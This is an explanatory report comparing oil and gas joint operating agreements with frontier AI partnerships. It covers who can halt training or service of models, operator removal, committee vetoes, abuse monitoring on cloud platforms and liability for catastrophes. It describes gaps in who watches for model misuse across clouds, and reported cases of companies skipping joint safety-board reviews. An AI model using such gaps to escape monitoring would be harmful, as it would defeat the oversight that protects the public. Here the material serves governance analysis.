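# Who can halt a frontier AI model and who pays for a catastrophe: AI partnerships compared with oil and gas joint operating agreements

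## The two kinds of partnership and what is being compared

Companies that share an oil or gas interest sign a joint operating agreement, which appoints one of them, the operator, to run the work and divides costs, votes and liabilities among them all. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, are also built through partnerships. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply the computing power and often sell access to the model. Investors, often the same cloud providers, put up the money. Both kinds of partnership do expensive work that can seriously harm people outside the agreement. Oil companies have spent decades writing down who may stop the work and who pays after an accident, but it is much harder to tell how far AI companies have done the same.

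### Why oil companies share a field

Oil and gas companies sometimes become co-owners without choosing to. *Old Faves and New Raves* (Kulander, 2015), a survey of American case law on joint operating agreements, lists the ways this can happen. Several owners of the same minerals may lease to different companies, or rules on well spacing may force neighbours to pool their leases. In other cases, companies choose to share ownership. As wells became deeper and more expensive during the first half of the twentieth century, companies took partners to spread the cost of a dry hole.

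Without a contract, the default law gives results that few co-owners want. In most American states, any co-owner may drill without asking the others. A co-owner who drills bears the whole loss if the well is dry but owes the others their share of the net profit if it succeeds. Profits are usually calculated separately for each well, so the driller cannot deduct the cost of a dry well from the profits of a later one.

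Companies that drill together under an oral agreement run a worse risk, because a court may find that they formed a partnership even if they didn't mean to. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them. In *State v. Harrington* (1966), according to Kulander, the owners of a Texas well had orally agreed to share its costs and profits. The owner in charge drilled the well at a slant, and for ten years it drew oil from under a neighbour's land. The Texas Supreme Court found a mining partnership and noted that the owners had not agreed to limit anyone's liability or control.

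The joint operating agreement exists largely to prevent that outcome. It replaces joint and several liability with several liability, so each company owes only its own share. Lowe (2017), in *The Joint Operating Agreement (JOA)*, describes the parties as "cotenants, not partners or shareholders". But a written disclaimer does not settle whether a partnership exists, because courts also look at who controls the work. The agreement therefore gives the operator exclusive control and leaves the non-operators, who own shares and pay their part of the costs, with a limited say. Curry (2021), in *The Model Form Joint Operating Agreement*, treats this delegation as essential to avoiding a partnership and warns drafters to protect it whenever they amend the standard text.

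Courts have mostly honoured the arrangement. In *Berchelmann v. Western Co.* (1963), an operator went bankrupt and its creditors sought payment from the non-operators. A Texas appeals court rejected their claims because the operator had run the work and used its own credit. But Kulander notes that a few jurisdictions have sided with creditors or injured people, and that a non-operator who ignores the agreement and takes an active part in operations could become jointly liable for the operator's debts and torts. Non-operators therefore accept less control in return for less liability, which ties the question of who can halt the work to the question of who pays.

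Suppose companies A, B and C own 50, 30 and 20 percent of an oil field, which are called their participating interests, and they make A the operator. A drills a well for $100 million and bills B for $30 million and C for $20 million, and the three divide the oil in the same proportions. Then the well blows out and does $1 billion of damage, which their contract treats as a shared loss. Under several liability, A owes $500 million, B $300 million and C $200 million. If C is bankrupt, its $200 million goes unpaid unless the contract makes A and B cover it. Under joint and several liability, a claimant could collect the full $1 billion from B, and B would have to seek A's and C's shares from them.

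Few companies write such a contract from scratch. At first many operators had their own preferred text, and negotiations dragged on over whose to use. The Ross Martin Company of Tulsa published the first widely used form in 1956. About ten years later, the trade association of landmen, the people who negotiate mineral leases, took it over. The association, now the American Association of Professional Landmen (AAPL), has revised the form, known as Form 610, several times. The 1989 edition, which followed a run of bankruptcies in the industry, dealt at greater length with partners who do not pay and made it simpler to remove an operator. A 2013 version added provisions for horizontal drilling, and the latest edition dates from 2015. Curry calls these forms the standard starting point in every producing region of the United States.

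Outside the United States, the best-known counterpart is the model international agreement of the Association of International Energy Negotiators (AIEN), formerly the Association of International Petroleum Negotiators (AIPN). Its users typically hold a licence or contract from a government, whereas American onshore companies often hold leases from private landowners. Lowe lists the agreement's 2012 edition alongside separate forms for Canada, Australia, Britain and American deep water. These forms are only starting points, and changing a phrase can change who bears a loss.

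### The AI partnerships

The three roles in an AI partnership are developer, cloud provider and investor. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees these partnerships as most likely an efficient division of labour, in which technology platforms supply capital and computing while independent developers build models and applications. He is writing about competition policy, and a partnership that builds models efficiently may not be well suited to halting them.

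The oldest of the large partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment. By April 2026, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner in *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), Microsoft held a significant stake in OpenAI, had access to its intellectual property until 2032, and could build the models into its own products and resell them through its Azure cloud. The terms keep changing. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described Microsoft in June as free to compete directly with OpenAI, and Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported in July that its access was no longer exclusive. The two companies are still closely tied, and OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, about 11 percent of Microsoft's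 total, by the figures in Bishop (2026), *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI also has other backers. The IPKat's *Vow renewal in Silicon Valley* (2026) mentions $110 billion of new funding from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and a separate cloud deal with Amazon.

Stargate is a data-centre venture that OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced in January 2025. SoftBank was to have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. This resembles the oil industry's split between the companies that pay and the one that runs the work, but the Stargate partners planned to share data centres, while OpenAI kept the models.

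Anthropic depends on a wider range of companies. Amazon is its main cloud provider and training partner, but Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells the models through all three of the largest clouds. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Partners with SpaceX to Expand AI Capacity* lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's head of product told Axios that the company also took all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre (*Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI, which Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranks among Anthropic's rivals.

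| Company | What it supplies to Anthropic | Sells Claude | Holds Anthropic shares | Builds rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud and its own chips | Yes, through Bedrock | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Cloud and its own chips | Yes, through Vertex AI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Yes, through Foundry | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcom | Leased chips, and credit to pay the rent | No | Yes | No |
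| SpaceX | A data centre | No | None reported | Yes, through xAI |

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. When Anthropic went public that November, seven companies from its supply chain, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought about $26 billion of its shares in a private sale (Anthropic, 2026). The shares are of a class that generally carries no vote, and Anthropic describes the holders of that class as primarily "strategic business partners" in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

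Broadcom's position is the most unusual because it is landlord, lender and shareholder at once. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept Anthropic's notes instead of cash for the rent, according to contracts published with the share offering and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). *L'IPO d'Anthropic* (Souissi, 2026) compares the money each company put into Anthropic's shares in 2026 with the computing payments due to it, and finds that Google, Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft and AMD all bought shares and are also due payments.

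Such overlaps affect who would halt a model. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026. A cloud provider in that position has the machines that run the model and a strong reason to keep them running. But a company that builds rival models might also gain if a competitor's model were halted. A developer could reasonably distrust a halt by such a partner, even if the safety grounds were good.

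Oil partners are often rivals as well, at the next lease auction or in the fuel market. The basic difference is that oil partners co-own a lease or licence, with one agreement governing the work on it, while AI partners hold separate assets. The developer has the model, the cloud provider has the data centres and the investor has its shares, and they are connected by supply, licence and share contracts. Partners' rights also vary between developers. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found that Anthropic had given Amazon no rights over its intellectual property comparable to Microsoft's over OpenAI's. An AI partner may therefore have a great deal of one kind of power and none of another, whereas an oil company's percentage stake usually determines its share of costs, output and votes.

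Many of the AI contracts are also secret. Anthropic published 33 exhibits when it filed for its share offering, but Rijo reports that it had blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the price of the chips and the revenue targets on which some of Google's money depends. American securities rules allow a company to withhold terms it treats as confidential and not material, so a clause that seems to be missing from an AI contract may have been redacted. Signed oil agreements are often private too, but the standard forms they are based on circulate widely, and according to Kulander, courts have interpreted almost every major provision, though not always consistently.

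A search found no earlier comparison of joint operating agreements with AI partnerships. Ankura's *Joint Ventures as the Operating System of AI Infrastructure* is the nearest work. It examines more than 100 AI infrastructure deals from 2021 to 2025 and finds that joint ventures make up over half of the strategic partnerships. Shared ownership is thus already common for data centres, but the large partnerships around OpenAI and Anthropic have not extended it to the models.

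### What can be halted, and what counts as a catastrophe

The comparison covers who can halt a frontier model and who bears the loss if it causes a catastrophe. The first question has to be split up because "stopping the model" can mean four things.

- Training is the long computing run in which the developer builds the model. Stopping it leaves an unfinished model and a great many idle chips.
- Internal use starts when the developer's own staff put a model to work without releasing it, for instance to write code or do research. Outsiders, and perhaps partners, may not know that the model exists.
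- Public release is the decision to let customers in. A halt at this point is a refusal or a delay, and nobody yet relies on the product.
- Continued service is the daily running of a model that customers have built into their own work. For Claude, a complete halt would have to reach three clouds as well as Anthropic's own service.

Oil work also has stages. Partners approve a well, drill it, and later decide whether to produce from it. Drilling roughly corresponds to training a model, and production to putting it into service. Internal use has no close match, because an oil company gains little from oil it doesn't sell.

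Halt authority can mean the legal right to stop one of these activities, the technical ability to do so, or both, and a party can have one without the other. The owner of a data centre can presumably cut the power whatever its contract allows. A developer may have the legal right to withdraw a model but need a cloud provider's help to do it. Microsoft's licence makes the question harder, because if OpenAI decided to withdraw a model, the parties would still have to settle whether Microsoft must remove it from its own products.

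This report takes its threshold for "catastrophe" from SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. Catastrophic harm here means harm on at least that scale to people outside the partnership, for example from a cyberattack or a biological weapon that a model helped to make. A developer's lost revenue and a fall in its partners' share prices do not count, however large. Who pays for catastrophic harm depends first on whom the victims can sue, and then on how the companies divide the cost among themselves.

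Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2026, doubts that expecting to pay for a disaster is enough to make a company stop in time. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, because what they find may later be used against them. Society relies heavily on developers to discover these dangers, so Ramakrishnan wants public bodies or credible independent experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are looking for the risks and reducing them. If this is right, a partner that must pay but has no right to see the evidence or stop the work is a poor safeguard.

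## The operator: who runs the work and how it can be replaced

A company that owns part of an oil field but does not run it depends heavily on the operator. It has to pay its share of the cost of the operator's ordinary mistakes, and it may be the last to hear of them. Joint operating agreements therefore set standards for the operator, and most modern ones also give the partners some way to replace it.

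### What the operator does

The partners normally choose one of themselves as operator and name it in the agreement. In *TAQA Bratani Ltd v Rockrose UKCS8 LLC* (2020), the English High Court considered the agreements for the Brae fields in the British North Sea, most of them signed in 1979 and 1980. The judgment quotes the terms governing the operator at length. Marathon Oil's British subsidiary had run the fields from the start. The operator need not be the largest owner. By the time of the trial, according to Judge Pelling, the largest interest was held by TAQA, an energy company ultimately controlled by the government of Abu Dhabi.

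The Brae operator has "exclusive charge" of all operations. It can do the work itself or hire contractors, and it decides how many people to employ, whom to choose and what to pay them. It must also pay the bills on time, keep creditors' claims off the joint property and arrange insurance. An operating committee with a representative from every partner supervises the operator. In *Cross Timbers Oil Co. v. Exxon Corporation* (2000), as Kulander recounts, a Texas appeals court explained that the non-operators had some say over the nature and scope of the work, but the operator alone decided how to carry it out.

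This independence also exposes the operator to claims. Lowe (2017), in *Some Recurring Issues in Operating Agreements*, describes the operator as an independent contractor, liable for its own torts and contracts.

The operator isn't supposed to profit from running the work. Under the Brae accounting procedure, it "neither gains nor loses" by acting as operator. It charges each partner a share of the costs, bears its own share, and earns its income by selling its part of the oil. In the earlier example, company A spends $100 million on a well and collects $50 million from B and C, without adding a fee.

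Partners have to police this rule because an operator can easily slip a profit margin into its overheads. *A Day in the Life of a JOA* (Laurent, 2011) describes a Texas dispute, *Paint Rock Operating v. Chisholm Exploration*, in which the operator had raised a fixed overhead charge of $400 a month for each well. It had also billed for repairs costing more than $10,000 without first sending the cost estimate the agreement required. The court sided with the non-operator on both points. If the work stops, an operator that earns no fee has none to lose, but it still loses the income from its own share of the oil.

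The 1989 edition of the AAPL form requires the operator to act as a "reasonably prudent operator" and to follow good oilfield practice and the law. Earlier editions required work in a "good and workmanlike manner", which most courts took to mean the same thing. Laurent explains that the prudent operator has average prudence for the trade. In Texas a jury decides whether an operator met the standard, and it needs expert witnesses because ordinary jurors don't know how a careful driller works. An exculpatory clause limits the damages a careless operator owes its partners.

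The 1989 form also lets the operator resign at any time by written notice, and treats it as having resigned if it ceases to exist, no longer owns an interest or can no longer do the job. The Brae operator must give six months' notice. If the partners cannot find a willing successor, the outgoing operator must appoint an independent one, with the British government's approval, before it can leave.

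### Removal for cause

Removing an operator that wants to stay is much harder, and how hard depends largely on the edition of the form. The 1956 AAPL form has no procedure for it. In *Cross Timbers*, the non-operators voted the operator out under a 1965 agreement that also had no removal procedure, and the operator refused to leave. The court would not read a right of removal into the contract, because that would have given the non-operators a power they had never bargained for.

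The 1977 and 1982 forms allow removal if the operator becomes insolvent or "fails or refuses to carry out its duties". The same forms contain an exculpatory clause, and lawyers still dispute whether it means partners must prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct before they can remove an operator. Kulander quotes one commentator's view that the two clauses together make an operator "virtually removal proof".

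The 1989 form makes the operator easier to remove. Non-operators with a majority of the remaining interests can remove it for "good cause", which includes a material breach of its duties as well as gross negligence. Kulander still thinks non-operators will struggle to win arguments about the quality of an operator's work. They have a stronger case if the operator defaults on its financial obligations. They can then vote in a replacement with immediate effect, and the form does not mention a period in which the operator could first fix the default.

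An operator may stay in place even after the non-operators vote to remove it. *Tri-Star Petroleum v. Tipperary* concerned a coalbed methane project in Australia covering 2.3 million acres. The non-operators voted to remove Tri-Star in January 1999 and again in November 2000, over its accounts and its work in the field. Tri-Star stayed, arguing that a court first had to decide whether the non-operators had good cause. A Texas trial court ordered it to hand over control while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2003, more than four years after the first vote. Laurent notes that if an operator files for bankruptcy, the automatic protection from creditors may also prevent its removal.

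### Removal at will: TAQA v RockRose

The Brae agreements also let the operating committee discharge the operator more simply, without giving a reason, at the end of any month on at least 90 days' notice. The operator's vote did not count, and the main agreement before the court required all the other partners to agree. A separate clause let an ordinary majority discharge the operator immediately, again without counting the operator's vote, but only in listed cases such as insolvency or a default that the operator did not start to fix within ten days.

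In February 2019 a small company, RockRose Energy, agreed to buy Marathon's British subsidiary, and with it the operator's role. TAQA, which had bid for the subsidiary and lost, then persuaded the other two partners, JX Nippon and Spirit Energy, that it should run the fields instead. That June the three voted unanimously to replace the operator and gave it 365 days' notice. The handover was expected to cost £5 million to £10 million, and TAQA promised to pay whatever JX and Spirit owed beyond their shares of the first £5 million.

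RockRose accepted that its partners had followed the procedure, but argued that the power had unwritten limits. It relied on *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), in which Britain's Supreme Court held that a party given discretion by a contract must not use it irrationally. It also argued that the agreements were "relational" contracts, meaning long-term arrangements built on trust, and so carried a duty of good faith. RockRose claimed that TAQA wanted the operatorship for its own profit and had used the cap on costs to win the other votes.

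Judge Pelling rejected these arguments, mainly because of the wording. The clause on immediate discharge listed conditions and the clause on discharge by notice had none, so the drafters evidently knew how to add conditions when they wanted them. The rule in *Braganza* covers decisions in which a party has to assess something or choose from a range of options, whereas here the partners only had to decide whether to keep the operator. Even if the agreements were relational, a court could not add a term that contradicted an express one. The agreements also stated that the companies were not partners in law, so each could vote in its own interest.

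RockRose's expert witness didn't help its case. He testified he had heard that Britain's state oil company put such a clause into a 1977 model agreement so it could take over a field "without reason" after a discovery.

The judge also considered the partners' motives, in case he was wrong about the contract. According to Bankes's summary of the evidence in *No Implied Duties When Voting to Discharge an Operator* (2020), TAQA wanted to save money by running Brae together with its other North Sea fields. All three companies also worried about the safety and financial risks of a small operator with no operating experience. The judge found none of this improper. Bankes thinks a Canadian court would have reached the same result, even though Canadian law recognises a broader principle of good faith.

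CMS, the law firm that represented the winning side, believes no group of non-operators had used such a power before. The British industry's 2009 model form leaves it out, but many older North Sea agreements still have it, and the 2012 international form includes it as an option. Lowe has suggested that the AAPL offer the option too.

The partners can replace the operator without anyone having to sell the field. RockRose lost the role but kept its share of the fields. Under the Brae agreement, the outgoing operator recovers its reasonable costs of leaving and hands over the joint property, cash and records.

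### Who operates a frontier model

Running a model involves several jobs. Someone has to store the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and load a copy onto the servers that answer customers. Someone may also review customers' prompts and the model's replies and block misuse. In AI, who is responsible for these jobs changes from one stage to the next and even between sales channels, whereas an oil company would expect the operator to be responsible for all of them.

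During the training run, the developer's role is fairly close to an oil operator's. It chooses the data and the design, and decides when the model is finished. It trains the model on a cloud provider's machines, much as an oil operator hires a drilling rig from a contractor, who does not become the operator by owning the rig. At this stage there is no customer traffic to monitor or filter.

The developer also runs its own service, though a cloud company sometimes handles access and billing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this for Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and can therefore see the traffic and apply its own filters.

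Amazon Bedrock also sells Claude to AWS customers, and AWS runs the servers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic staff have no access to the servers. AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also does the monitoring. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing all traffic for up to 30 days and running automated checks on it. AWS staff may then review whatever the checks flag. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

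Anthropic still sets some of the terms. When AWS introduced the storage requirement in June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that it was Anthropic's policy on every platform offering the new models, not AWS's decision. At that time, AWS had a setting that allowed Bedrock to share customers' traffic with developers. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* rules out such sharing, and AWS itself carries out the human review that the developer requires. The coverage has gaps, since AWS stores nothing for some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and has exempted certain business customers until the end of 2026. Anthropic knows the model best but has to rely on AWS to spot misuse on Bedrock.

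On Microsoft Foundry, the operator depends on whose model the customer picks. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, filters their output and has its own employees review suspicious traffic, none of which OpenAI can see. With Claude, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. This holds even for the version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft's machines handle everything from the incoming request to the computation, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Content that the automatic safeguards flag can go to Anthropic's safety staff, InfoQ (2026) reported in July.

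Google Cloud offers Claude in one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. In Google's managed service, long known as Vertex AI and now part of its Agent Platform, Google allocates computing power and switches to other machines when some fail, according to SecurityBrief. Google Cloud also tells customers to keep 30 days of logs to track misuse by their own users, which leaves part of the monitoring to the customers.

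| Service | Where the weights run | Who operates it | Who looks for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS servers | AWS | AWS, partly on Anthropic's terms |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google servers | Google | Customers, at least in part |
| Claude on Foundry, Azure-hosted | Microsoft servers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
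| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft servers | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Stargate's founders named OpenAI as the operator and made SoftBank responsible for the finances of a programme of up to $500 billion. By September 2025 the companies had moved from one venture with fixed roles to a set of separate deals. That month OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites, three of which OpenAI would develop with Oracle and two with SoftBank. By then OpenAI was using the Stargate name for its whole data-centre programme.

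### Could partners replace an AI operator?

An oil field normally has one operator at a time, so the partners know whom to ask when something looks wrong, but a single Claude model can have three or more. If someone used the model to prepare an attack, AWS should have noticed if it happened on Bedrock, and Anthropic if it happened on Foundry. The warning signs might also be spread across several services, so that no one company saw them all.

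The comparison fails most clearly on removing the operator. No partner is known to have the right to take a model away from its developer, although redactions in the contracts make it impossible to rule one out. The Brae partners could replace their operator because they owned the field together. An AI developer owns its model, so a partner that removed the developer would normally have no model to run.

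Microsoft comes closest to being an exception, because it has access to OpenAI's intellectual property and already runs OpenAI's models on its own servers. It might be able to keep a model running if OpenAI collapsed, but that would not let it stop OpenAI from running the same model elsewhere. A developer that sells through several clouds can drop one and keep its model. In AI, the company that runs the servers may therefore be easier to replace than the company that makes the decisions.

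It is unclear whether AI partners should have a right like TAQA's. The ruling let TAQA vote out an operator whose job it wanted for itself. Anthropic's main cloud providers are also its rivals, so it could reasonably fear that they would remove it for commercial reasons. The Brae requirement of unanimity would give some protection. Removal would still be too slow to stop a dangerous model, since the Brae clause required at least 90 days' notice and the partners gave a year.

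The incentives also differ, because an oil operator is supposed to earn nothing from the role itself, while cloud providers sell managed AI services as a business. No accounting rule like the one in the Brae agreement makes them indifferent to how much work they do.

AI also has less settled practice for judging whether an operator was prudent. Lowe counts nearly a million producing oil and gas wells in the United States, most of them under at least one operating agreement, so an expert witness can compare a disputed well with many others. Only a handful of companies have trained frontier models, for only a few years and with methods that change from one model to the next. An expert could describe what other developers did but would find it harder to say whether that was enough.

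One could reply that a standard has begun to form. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they promise to have in place before release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and explain how they take account of recognised standards and industry best practices. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code.

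A court could use these documents much as it uses evidence of good oilfield practice. They would probably help most where a developer had broken its own promises. Showing that the promises were too weak would be harder, because each developer writes its own framework and can revise it. The oil standard has a similar weakness, since it requires only average prudence, which would be low in a careless industry. The European code also applies to companies as providers of their own models, so it gives little guidance on how carefully AWS should review the Claude traffic that Anthropic cannot see.

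## Votes, vetoes and the right to know

Oil partners replace the operator only as a last resort. Otherwise they influence the work by voting on it, usually in an operating committee, and by inspecting data, accounts and sites. Microsoft and OpenAI tried something similar with a joint safety board, but competition law gives other AI companies reason to be wary of copying it.

### How an operating committee votes

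Each partner's vote on the committee counts in proportion to its participating interest. The 2012 international model form leaves a blank for the partners to fill in the percentage of votes that a proposal needs to pass. It also requires support from at least two parties from different corporate groups, so that a company with a large majority can't decide everything alone. Partners often demand unanimity for steps that are hard to reverse, such as giving up the licence or changing the agreement.

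American onshore agreements usually have no standing committee. Under the AAPL form, any partner can propose a well, and the others then normally have 30 days to decide whether to join.

In a committee, a small change in the voting threshold can give a partner a veto or take it away. In the earlier example, A, B and C own 50, 30 and 20 percent of a field.

| Pass mark | Who can approve a proposal | Who has a veto |
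|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | A alone, or B and C together | Nobody |
| At least 50%, from two or more parties | Any two partners | Nobody |
| More than 50% | A with either B or C | A |
| At least 75% | A and B together | A and B |
| At least 85% | All three together | A, B and C |

A partner has a veto if the other partners' shares add up to less than the pass mark. If the pass mark is 75 percent, B can block a proposal because A and C have only 70 percent between them, but C can't because A and B have 80 percent.

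These vetoes can block work from starting, but they may not help a partner stop it. Suppose the pass mark is 75 percent and all three partners approve a well. Halfway through, B sees worrying pressure readings and proposes to stop. That proposal also needs 75 percent, so A can defeat it and B must keep paying. Raising the pass mark therefore makes work harder to stop by vote as well as harder to start.

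Oil companies reduce this problem by deciding on each stage separately. Under the AAPL form, once a well reaches its planned depth, the partners decide again whether to pay to complete it for production. AI partners could do the same by requiring separate approval for training, internal use and public release. They would also need an approval for continued service that expires unless they renew it, because a partner that could veto only the release would lose its power once the model launched.

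Oil partners also vote on spending. Under the international form, the operator proposes a yearly work programme and budget. For large items, it must also send the partners an authorisation for expenditure, which estimates the cost of a single job. The operator can usually overspend a budget item by a small margin, often 10 percent, without asking again. If it exceeds that margin without approval, it may have to bear the extra cost itself. Approval normally also commits the partners that voted against the work, unless the agreement lets them stay out.

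This system makes the operator explain a risky job before it spends its partners' money, whereas AI financing is tied to other events. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes supplier contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and which chip deliveries trigger payments. A supplier may therefore have a say over funding without having to approve a particular model. In November 2026, Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion of promised financing early by buying shares, so Anthropic no longer had to meet the conditions attached to that money.

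### What non-operators can find out

A vote does little to protect a partner that learns of a danger too late. Under the international form, the operator must send its partners drilling reports, well logs and test results as the work proceeds. The AAPL form lets non-operators visit the site at their own risk, watch operations and inspect the books. Under the usual accounting procedures, they have two years from the end of a calendar year to audit the operator's charges for that year.

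Audits are good at finding overcharging but come too late to prevent an accident. The daily reports are more useful for safety, if the non-operator has staff who can interpret them. A partner that chooses not to help pay for a well generally can't see the data from it.

For a frontier model, the equivalent of a well log would be the results of tests for dangerous abilities, along with reports of serious misuse. A cloud provider would need them before release to use a veto sensibly. It would also need some access to the people who ran the tests, since a model can pass a badly designed test. But a rival could learn from the same results how good the new model is and how the developer trained it.

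### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI came closest to an operating committee for AI with their joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and together defined capability thresholds. A model whose abilities crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product.

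Staff documented in detail how they had looked for risks and reduced them. Their records covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where appropriate. The companies put several frontier models, including GPT-4, through the process. Microsoft then reviewed the safety of each finished product itself, because filters and other protections can change how a model behaves.

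On paper, the board was better suited to AI than an ordinary operating committee, because the model's abilities triggered the review, regardless of how much money was involved. But Microsoft did not explain how the board voted, what happened in a tie or whether a refusal bound both companies.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, without the board's approval, on users of its Bing search engine who did not know what they were testing. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their account. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article, attributes the test to "someone at Microsoft", which leaves open how senior that person was.

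Microsoft's account of its Indian tests changed over time. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the new Bing chatbot months earlier. Semafor quoted a Microsoft statement that the company had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. This statement could be true of the first tests but omit what happened in 2022. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam Online, the company later confirmed that they had.

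OpenAI's part is harder to reconstruct. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, but its leaders did not learn at the time that Microsoft had gone ahead. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The summary doesn't make clear when Altman found out. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

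The advice may also have been part of a broader disagreement. In June 2023 The Tribune relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing too early. Microsoft went ahead with that too.

OpenAI has faced its own accusations of avoiding safety reviews. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. She said Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. Futurism calls it an internal board, so it may not have been the joint one.

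Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Piedmont Exedra reported that he was giving an opinion on facts Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume. The jury also saw McCauley's recorded testimony, in which she said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A safety board also depends on what managers tell it, because it can't review a model that nobody brings to it.

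Neither company appears to have announced whether the joint board still exists. By September 2026, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's own board had the final say on releasing new models, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a short user-posted item on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says more cautiously that the committee oversees risk management at OpenAI. If the joint board has lapsed, Microsoft has lost a formal say in OpenAI's releases, and OpenAI has lost one in how Microsoft uses its models.

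If an oil operator drilled without approval, its partners could refuse to pay for the well. No comparable penalty for Microsoft is publicly known. The board might have worked better if a company that missed a review had faced a penalty, such as losing its right to use the next model.

### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's partners have much less formal power than one might expect from their investments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering, describes five classes of common stock.

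| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
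| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

According to the prospectus figures in Zinner, Amazon owned about 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13.4 percent after the November 2026 offering, before a small dilution from extra shares. In an oil field, a 14.6 percent interest would normally carry 14.6 percent of the votes, and a veto if decisions required more than 85.4 percent. Amazon's non-voting shares give it no say in electing directors, who are themselves several steps removed from a decision to release a model.

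Contracts also limit the stakes. Rijo reports that one of them caps Amazon's stake at 12 percent. The prospectus gives a higher figure, so the cap may cover only some of Amazon's shares or may have changed. According to EconoTimes, Google's purchase agreement let the companies reduce the number of shares Google bought if the full amount would put its stake above an ownership threshold.

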